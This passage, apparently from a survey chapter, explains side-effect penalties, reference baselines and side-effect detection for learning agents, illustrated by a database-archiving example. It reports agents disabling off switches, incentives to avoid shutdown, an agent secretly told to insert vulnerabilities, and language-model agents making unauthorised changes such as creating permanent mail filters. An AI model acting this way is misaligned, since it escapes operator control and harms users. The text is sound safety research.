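The measure works less well with many records. Without discounting, each deletion puts two-thirds of the still-reachable database states out of reach, so the total penalty after $k$ deletions is $1-3^{-k}$. The first deletion adds 0.67 to the penalty, and the tenth adds only 0.00003. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. They also note that the exact calculation is feasible only in very small environments, because it compares every pair of states. A database with a thousand records would have $3^{1000}$ states.

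### Penalising changed abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

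$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the auxiliary goals are answering a customer's questions and saving storage space. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 16 on the questions and 4 on storage, a total of 20. After archiving the record it could earn 15 and 4, and after deleting it, 6 and 5. Archiving therefore changes the two values by a total of 1, or 0.05 when divided by 20, and deleting changes them by 11, or 0.55. With $\lambda = 0.67$, which Turner and colleagues use by default, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.37. If archiving earns a task reward of 0.2 and deleting earns 0.3, the agent archives the record.

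The storage that deletion frees adds to the penalty, since Turner and colleagues count gains in ability as well as losses. They do so because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues also found that the auxiliary goals can be random. In one test environment, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They suggest this works because an agent that loses the ability to achieve one goal often loses the ability to achieve others. For example, broken factory equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers intended.

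### Four reference outcomes

Both measures need a reference outcome, and a poor choice can give the agent new reasons to do harm. Suppose that over ten nights the baseline archives 100 stale records and sends 100 unneeded emails, while a colleague edits 40 other records. In the table, each changed record and each email counts as one difference, whether good or bad.

| Reference outcome | Agent copies the baseline | Agent archives but sends no emails | What would lower the penalty |
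|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 240 | 140 | undoing the colleague's edits |
| Inaction since the start | 200 | 100 | restoring the archived records |
| Inaction from the current step | 200 | 100 | making fewer changes, but not undoing any |
| The baseline's own behaviour | 0 | 100 | sending the needless emails |

If side effects are measured against the starting state, the agent is penalized for the colleague's 40 edits, so it has a reason to reverse them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent takes it off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be an irreversible change. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say a penalty encourages interference if, when the task earns no reward, the agent could score better by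 departing from the default course of events. The database agent fits this definition because it would score better by reversing the edits.

If the reference is inaction since the start, the edits incur no penalty, because the colleague would have made them anyway. But the agent can benefit from offsetting, which means undoing the results of its own work. It can archive a record, collect the reward and then restore the record so that the outcome matches the reference again. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

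Inaction from the current step, also called stepwise inaction, removes this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for each change once. Restoring the 100 records would count as 100 more changes and raise the total from 200 to 300.

The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to correct its mistakes. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty includes predicted effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes a broken vase and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend using inaction since the start as the baseline.

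### When the baseline policy is the reference

An operator who already has a safe baseline might use the outcome of running it as the reference. The 2020 paper allows any policy as the reference, but its authors intend the policy to represent what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". They leave default outcomes out of the penalty because the agent didn't cause them. That reason applies to the colleague's edits but not to the 100 emails, which the agent itself sends whenever it runs the baseline.

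If side effects are measured against the baseline, the 100 emails that the baseline sends add nothing to the penalty. But if the penalty covers all differences from the baseline, a learner that stops sending those emails gets the same penalty as one that sends 100 extra. The penalty then discourages the improvement that the operators would want.

If the penalty covers only added harm, the learner isn't penalised for stopping or for continuing, so it keeps sending the emails if they earn even a little reward. Relative reachability behaves roughly like this because it penalises only lost options, and an agent that holds back an email can still send it later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also penalises only changes for the worse, but it measures them against inaction from the current step.

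One solution is to keep the baseline as the fallback but measure side effects against inaction. The 100 emails then incur the same penalty whether the learner or the baseline sends them. Useful archiving is also penalized, so the operators have to set its reward high enough to compensate. Another possible reference is a person. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy proposed comparing an agent's performance with that of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. If a clerk would have sent 30 of the emails, the other 70 would count against the agent.

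### Gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. Each tests whether the agent avoids a different unwanted behavior: pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

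| Penalty and reference | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, current step | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction since the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only, current step | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

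As the theory predicts, using the starting state as the baseline led to interference with the pallet, and using inaction since the start led to offsetting with the vase. The version of AUP that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A version without a model disabled the off switch, because the shutdown came too late for a one-step comparison to detect it.

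Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern. They scored behaviour in the sushi environment on a scale from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired). With the starting state as the reference, agents with either penalty scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either kind of inaction as the reference, agents with either penalty scored close to 1. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using a performance measure hidden from the agent, which operators facing unknown side effects couldn't do.

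The 2020 paper's method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, except those that inaction would also have made impossible. With the reward calculated exactly, the agent avoided both side effects and interference in the four environments where this was feasible. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest environment, a puzzle with three boxes. There, an agent using a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

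### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread across the grid. The first agents trained in it did their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife measures side effects over a series of steps after the episode ends, so the patterns have time to settle.

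Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) trained AUP agents there with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random observations. They measured how much each agent disturbed patterns of green cells, compared with how the patterns would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

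| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

They also tried penalising any difference from the starting state. In the two tasks where AUP helped least, this penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting state is a reasonable reference if only the agent changes things, but a colleague also edits the database.

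These results come from the levels on which the agents trained. AUP was also sensitive to its penalty strength $\lambda$, and at high values the agent stopped moving. More importantly for safe exploration, Turner and colleagues warn that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Their agent began with 100,000 steps of random exploration, which on a live database could cause the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent. A side-effect penalty therefore can't replace a safe baseline or a switching rule, though it can be used with them.

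### Criticisms and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that doing nothing is not always safe. A car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The 2018 paper on relative reachability had acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that if inaction always leads to a crash, an agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Both papers suggest a better reference policy, such as following the road. But a policy that drives safely can have side effects of its own, and an agent measured against it is not penalized for causing the same ones.

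Offsetting is also harder to deal with than the vase example suggests, because closing the front door is offsetting too, and it is desirable. One reply is to allow all offsetting and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. The database agent would earn a little for each night that a stale record remains archived, so restoring it would lose reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

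- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects.
- Many tasks have no point at which they are finished.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown.

One proposal is to use a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo any other effects. This works only for tasks with a definite goal, and someone has to supply the causal model.

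In chaotic environments, small disturbances grow, so any action eventually makes the world very different from what it would have been, and a strong penalty on that difference stops the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes. For example, an email might change which customers phone tomorrow without changing how many are likely to phone or why. They knew of no method that had implemented this idea.

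Their most basic objection is that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. A chemical plant penalized by the mass of its waste will choose a small amount of poison over a large amount of oxygen. Adjusting the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, may not help. In the database example, deletion earns 0.3 and changes the agent's abilities by 0.55. Suppose the agent's only other options are to do nothing or to merge the record with a newer copy, which earns 0.2 and harmlessly changes its abilities by 0.5. The agent deletes the record when $\lambda$ is below about 0.55 and does nothing when it is higher, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it merge.

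This also limits the usual advice to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of suitable values can be so narrow that a designer misses it, and the agent goes from inactive to unsafe. Better auxiliary goals could reduce the penalty for harmless changes, but to choose them the designer has to specify what matters, which these penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

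### What "doing nothing" means for an agent with tools

An agent that does nothing in a gridworld stays where it is, but an agent with tools may have started a process that continues after the agent stops acting. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) mentions an agent that ran "yes", a command that prints the same line until somebody stops it, while the surrounding system kept recording the output. The recording would keep growing even if the agent made no more tool calls.

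Suppose the database agent schedules a job that emails ten owners every night. "Doing nothing" could then mean at least three things:

- The agent makes no further calls. The job keeps running, so under the current-step reference later emails cost nothing. If the penalty looks 30 nights ahead, the agent pays for 300 emails when it schedules the job, and it gets nothing back for cancelling the job the next day. A penalty on all changes would even charge it again for cancelling.
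- The agent and everything it started stop. Each night's emails then count, and cancelling the job ends the penalty. But stopping can do damage of its own, for example if the agent is halfway through moving records to a new system.
- The operators never deployed the agent. All of its emails count from the first night, but somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it, and the incentive to undo useful work returns.

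For running processes, a sensible reference is probably an orderly shutdown that finishes or reverses half-done work and cancels scheduled jobs. Operators would have to write that shutdown routine for each set of tools.

Reading isn't always the same as doing nothing. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in environments where looking at something can prevent a change they need to make later, and they can't undo this within the episode.

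In a sandbox, operators can compute a reference outcome by saving the system's state and rerunning it without the agent's action. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) similarly tries different kinds of action from the same saved state to train a controller for a tool-using agent. Operators can't compute a reference outcome this way on a live database, because they can't rerun what customers did. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues more broadly that existing measures of impact require observable states, which makes them hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments.

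### Tests on language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest recent test of AUP on language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models, each of which rates the proposed action and a cautious fallback action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each model's two ratings. The method raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it after a safe action, so that the long-run violation rate approaches a target the user chooses.

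They tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which players can gain by behaving unethically. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 |

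The penalty halved violations while lowering reward only slightly, but reducing violations further removed most of the agent's gain over the fallback. In a coding test, a stronger agent had secret instructions to insert vulnerabilities, and the method also kept it close to the chosen rates.

The guarantee assumes that the fallback never causes a violation. This is true by definition in the game, because the fallback is the option with the fewest violations and only violations beyond that number count. The database baseline does cause violations, because it stops refunds. Each time somebody notices a stopped refund, $\lambda$ rises and pushes the agent closer to that baseline. Overman and Bayati also say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

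In other tests, the agent gets more direct information about what counts as harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents from different teams ask each other for favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the share of all favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* includes the gridworld with the box and the corner. Agents that received a simple danger warning after harmful steps learned to take the safe detour. An agent that received only the reward wrote itself a rule never to move away from the goal.

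Some recent work on tool-using agents measures side effects against what the user authorised or what the task needs, rather than against inaction. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) lowers an agent's reward when it uses more authority than its task requires. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any unauthorised change as damage. Agents made such changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous.

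Authorisation suits the database example better than inaction in some respects. The colleague's edits and the archiving the agent was asked to do don't count against it, while needless emails do unless somebody approved them. But the operators authorised the archiving without knowing that it stops refunds, so measuring against authorisation wouldn't count the stopped refunds as a side effect.

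## How can hidden side effects be found and the baseline corrected?

The database agent's operators have to discover that refunds have stopped, decide whether that matters, change the baseline policy and show that the new version is safe.

### Comparing the system before and after

A program can find unexpected changes without a list of possible harms. It saves the state of the whole system before and after a run, lists every difference, and drops the ones the task required from that list. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must mark five unread invoice emails as read. The check requires those five changes and forbids any change to other messages, so the agent fails if it marks only four of the invoices or also marks an unrelated message.

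AppWorld, a test environment for agents, applies this idea to nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, graded with hand-written tests. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) explains that the tests compare the databases before and after a run to check that the agent made all the expected changes and no unexpected ones.

Hand-written tests can still miss a change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last write in each. In six tasks, the repeat added data and the run still passed. In three of the six, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests match new requests to coworkers by name, so they miss a second request to the same person. When Abrich added a count of new records, the tests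 caught all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. The original tests did reject all 168 runs with incomplete or incorrect work.

Developers also use these tests as rewards. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner requests, and all three would give full reward to a run with a duplicate request. Abrich didn't train any agents, so it is unknown whether training would make duplicates more common.

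A check can also miss side effects because the agent's actions erase the evidence. In WorkArena, a set of browser tasks for agents, a script in the web page records when an agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases that record. When Abrich ran the check once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. The record therefore needs to be kept where the agent's actions can't erase it.

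For the database agent, the comparison has to include the billing program, and a stopped refund may not show up until the next billing date. On the live system, the comparison would also include every edit by a colleague. The operators can avoid both problems by making two copies of the whole system, running the baseline on only one, and moving both clocks forward by a month. Apart from random variation, any difference between the copies then comes from the baseline.

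### Unsafe changes in simulated offices

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used before-and-after comparisons to measure how often language-model agents do harm in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. They tested six models on 44 tasks, including 24 safety tasks with a trap, such as a confidential file the agent must not share. A safety-task run received a negative score, and counted as unsafe, if the agent took a harmful action.

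With full instructions for using the services, agents acted unsafely in 7 to 33 percent of runs of the safety tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych cite this range as a share of all runs, but it covers only tasks designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary work could differ. In the one agent program that ran all six models, the models were almost never unsafe without the instructions, because they could hardly do anything. With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most ordinary tasks in that program and also tied for the highest unsafe rate, at 23 percent.

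Some of the harm came from doing too much. When asked to clean up a mailbox once, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters, which would have kept acting on new mail. Comparing the mailbox's settings before and after the task reveals the filters immediately, while looking at the tidy inbox might not. The scoring programs give negative scores only for harms that their designers anticipated, so a person has to read the full list of differences to find something like the stopped refunds.

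### The odds of seeing a side effect

A comparison can detect a side effect only if it happens during the test. If it happens in 1 run of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs is

$$1-0.999^{500} \approx 0.39,$$

or 39 percent. By the $3/n$ rule, a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 runs.

Stopped refunds are far more common. The baseline archives ten records a night, and 9 percent of those customers are due refunds, so the probability that the problem shows up is $1-0.91^{10}$, or 61 percent, in one night and 99 percent within five. The operators missed it for years because they never compared the billing records.

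Testers are more likely to find rare side effects if they deliberately include unusual cases. For example, if an effect occurs only for the 1 in 1,000 customers on an old contract, a test that includes one customer from each contract type finds it in a single run. This works only if the database records the feature that triggers the effect.

Some effects never appear in the comparison. It shows that the agent sent a notice, but not how the recipient reacted. A customer annoyed by the notice might close an account six weeks later, and nothing in the records would connect the two.

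A randomised trial could find the connection. The operators would send notices to a random half of the owners and compare how many in each half close their accounts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, they would need about 2,300 owners in each half. At ten archived records a night, reaching that number would take 15 months.

### Asking which changes people mind

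Most differences between the two copies will be harmless, such as a new "last modified" date. Software can't tell which ones matter, because many side effects are bad only if they go against somebody's preferences, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out. But asking people about every change would exhaust them.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe an agent that may interrupt its user once, with a question about at most $k$ features of the world. It works as follows:

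1. The agent sorts the features into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until somebody gives permission, it leaves the uncertain ones alone.
2. It finds the best policy on the assumption that it may change every uncertain feature, and notes which ones that policy changes. It then forbids those changes in various combinations and finds the best policy for each. If none of these policies changes a feature, the agent never needs to ask about it.
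3. For each possible question, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most reward it could miss by asking that question instead of another.
4. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, then follows the best policy that changes only permitted features.

Suppose the database agent can flag stale records for review, which earns a reward of 2 and is known to be safe. It also has three options with higher rewards, each of which changes one uncertain feature. Archiving the records earns 10 but stops refunds, moving them to cold storage earns 8 but hides them from staff searches, and merging them earns 5 but alters contact histories. The agent may ask about only one of these features.

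| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I stop refunds? | no, but hiding records would have been fine | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| May I hide records from searches? | no, but stopping refunds would have been fine | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| May I alter contact histories? | no, but stopping refunds would have been fine | 10 − 2 = 8 |

It therefore asks about refunds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6-by-6 grid. A robot had to reach a switch and didn't know which of ten carpets it was allowed to dirty. The method's questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it found them much faster. A simpler method built its question in steps, each time adding the features that seemed most useful. It did nearly as well when $k$ was small but fell behind at medium values of $k$. The researchers scored the questions mathematically and involved no people,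 so they didn't test whether users would understand them.

The agent also needs information about what each action changes before it can ask whether those changes matter. Before the comparison, the database agent has no information that archiving affects refunds, so it can't ask about that effect.

### Learning from approvals and corrections

An agent can learn about side effects from people's reactions to its actions instead of asking them about features. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) use feedback or the agent's own exploration to learn a penalty for side effects. They found that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases, which affect which side effects the agent identifies.

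*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose among several kinds of feedback. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, pick the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where its earlier predictions were wrong. To choose a kind of feedback, it considers how much it has learned from that kind before, how much effort that kind demands and how likely the person is to respond. A classifier trained on the answers predicts whether an action in a new situation has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

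In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as much side-effect harm as the best competing methods, or less. Avoiding side effects could worsen performance on the task itself. In a city where the robot damaged any grass it crossed, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew the true penalties. The robot needed the fewest answers when it learned from corrections, but a person has to watch it constantly to correct it. In three of the tasks a program supplied the answers, and in the fourth they came from recordings of people playing a video game.

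Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. But a clerk who reviews the database agent's archive calls would see only a status change, not the refund that stops elsewhere, and would approve the call. Reviewing ten calls a night would also take 3,650 answers a year. If the operators instead ask the clerk once about each kind of difference the comparison found, a dozen answers might be enough.

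### Inferring preferences from how people left things

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose a method that doesn't ask anybody anything. If people have walked around a room for years and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact, they probably care about the vase. Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences $\theta$. For each one, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the world in its present state $s_0$:

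$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0\mid\theta).$$

It picks the preferences that make this probability highest and adds them to the reward that the designer specified.

Suppose that before the company had an agent, clerks archived 50 stale records, and none of those customers had refunds due. If the clerks had paid no attention to refunds, the chance of this would be $0.91^{50}$, or less than 1 percent. An agent could infer from these records that it should avoid archiving customers with refunds due, even if nobody had written that down. But it has to use records from before the baseline started, because the baseline has since archived many customers with refunds due, and the agent would wrongly infer that people wanted this.

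Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small gridworlds. The robot avoided a vase and a toy train on its route, learned to collect apples because it saw apples in a basket, and put a battery in the train to keep it running. Relative reachability, which penalises lost options, also protected the vase and the train, but it didn't lead the robot to collect apples, and it kept the train running only when the stated reward included that goal. In the fifth gridworld, the vase stood where the person would never have walked, so finding it intact didn't show that the person cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where the person had started and considered every possible starting position.

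The same weakness affects the database agent. If clerks never had a tool for archiving in bulk, the agent can't learn from the state of the database about harm that only bulk archiving can cause. The algorithm also needed a complete model of the environment and a hand-written list of features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with neural networks and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state, but that setting is still very different from a company's records.

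### What a new safety cost does to the baseline

Suppose the operators decide that each stopped refund counts as 1 unit of harm. The baseline's harm then rises from 0.2 to 1.1 units a night, which exceeds the safety limit. Every method that relied on the baseline's margin below that limit loses its guarantee. OptPess-LP has no safe policy to start from, and SOOPER's switching rule would switch to a policy that itself exceeds the limit.

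The old safety evidence also no longer applies, because it was about a different cost. The operators may be able to recover some of it by checking which archived customers were owed refunds and rescoring the old nights, but only if the billing history still exists.

Adding a cost cannot enlarge the feasible set, and it can leave the set empty. If the law requires the company to archive ten stale records a night and notify the owners, and it has no way to check for refunds, every policy has a cost of about 1.1, which exceeds the budget. The operators then have to raise the budget, change the requirement or stop.

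*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) shows how an agent can find out whether a safe policy exists. Suppose the agent has two ways of clearing a record. Both hide the record from staff, but one also emails the owner, and the other also adds a task to a manager's list. Nobody has said which of these effects are acceptable. If people accept every effect of at least one method, a safe policy exists; otherwise, none does.

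The agent chooses the question that should bring it closest to proving either that a safe policy exists or that none does. Suppose hiding records has a 50 percent chance of being acceptable and the other two effects have 60 percent each. If the agent asks about hiding first, a "no" proves that no safe policy exists, and the agent needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with an effect more likely to be acceptable, it needs 2.24. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, this method needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. If no safe policy exists, the agent stops and tells the user.

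### Bringing the baseline back within budget

At 1.1 units for ten records, the baseline costs 0.11 per record. If the operators change only the number of records, they have these options:

| Repair | Records archived a night | Expected harm | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.10 | none |
| Project onto the budget | 9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reserve a margin by aiming for 0.5 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
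| Accept a 20 percent loss of reward | 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike projection, which leaves almost no slack, a margin allows for an omission that nobody has found yet. But we can't tell from the data how large the margin should be. In this case the hidden cost was 4.5 times the stated one, and few companies would accept a margin that large.

Saisubramanian and colleagues instead limit how much task reward the agent may give up to minimise side effects. They call this allowance "slack", which is a different quantity from the slack in the table. The 20 percent allowance happens to bring the baseline within budget, but a 5 percent allowance would leave the harm at about 1.05. Because the method can't enforce a strict limit on harm, it suits harms that people would like to reduce.

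A better repair is for the agent to look up each customer's refunds before archiving and skip any customer who is due one. It can still archive ten records a night by checking about eleven, which takes about 42 of its 50 calls if reading, looking up, archiving and notifying take one call each. Projection by Kullback–Leibler divergence would not find this repair, because the baseline never looks up refunds.

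The company could also change the agent's environment instead of the agent. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies small changes that people make to the environment so that the agent's side effects do less damage. An engineer could change the billing program so that it pays refunds to archived customers. This would protect customers from every agent and clerk, but only if no other program depends on the old behaviour.

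### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the company chooses the lookup. The operators first pause the learned policy that archives forty records a night and does 4.6 units of harm, and then they pause the baseline. If the baseline has run for 570 nights, it has stopped about 513 refunds, so the operators use its log to find those customers and pay them. The late payments are compensation, since some customers will have gone without money they needed.

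The operators then add the lookup to the baseline's code. A refund could still become due between the lookup and the archive call, so they have the database reject the call if a refund is due at that moment. They also add stopped refunds to the safety cost, so the learner can't drop the lookup to save time.

The new baseline policy has to be tested again. Only nine in a hundred customers have refunds due, which is the case the new rule covers, so the operators choose 300 of these customers and run the baseline on a copy of the system. If it archives none of them, the $3/n$ formula gives 95 percent confidence that the new rule fails at most 1 percent of the time. The agent meets about one such customer a night, so the expected harm from stopped refunds is at most 0.01 a night.

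The harm from misdirected notices must still fit within the rest of the budget. From the 570 nights of logs, the operators could conclude only that it was below 1, and they would need about ten more nights to conclude that it is below 0.99. These logs remain valid if customers without refunds due are no more likely to have outdated addresses than other customers. Each of the two limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the operators can be at least 90 percent confident in the total.

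The baseline can now run again, but the proven slack is almost zero. The learner can't explore until the operators have the longer record needed to show that the cost is well below the budget. The learner also has no data on lookups, because the old baseline never made any.

### Can the list of harms ever be complete?

The repair fixes only the harm that the operators found. Archiving a record might also remove the customer from a list for safety recalls, and no test of refunds would reveal that. Critics can fairly object that each certificate covers only a list of harms, which will always be incomplete. Penalizing change in general requires no such list, but it also discourages harmless changes.

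The usual response is to release the policy in stages, so that the next omission does little damage before somebody notices it. Li and colleagues propose a version of this for office agents but haven't tried it. They would let an agent work in more areas as it passes tests in each, an idea they borrow from graduated licensing for self-driving cars.

Suppose an undiscovered effect harms nine in a hundred archived customers, and somebody notices after 90 nights. If the agent archives ten records a night, the effect harms 81 people by then. If the first stage allows only one record a night, the effect harms about eight. The permissions on the agent's account should enforce this limit, because a faulty policy may also exceed its quota.

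Staging works less well for rare effects, because a stage small enough to limit the damage may be too small to reveal them. If an effect harms 1 customer in 1,000, a first stage of 90 records has a 91 percent chance of producing no cases. The stage is also far too small for the randomised comparison of account closures, which needs thousands of customers.

The reply therefore holds for harm that is fairly common, is discovered before the stage ends and affects one customer at a time. It fails if one mistake can ruin the whole database, because that mistake could happen even in the first stage. For such actions, the operators have to withhold the tool or make its effects reversible.
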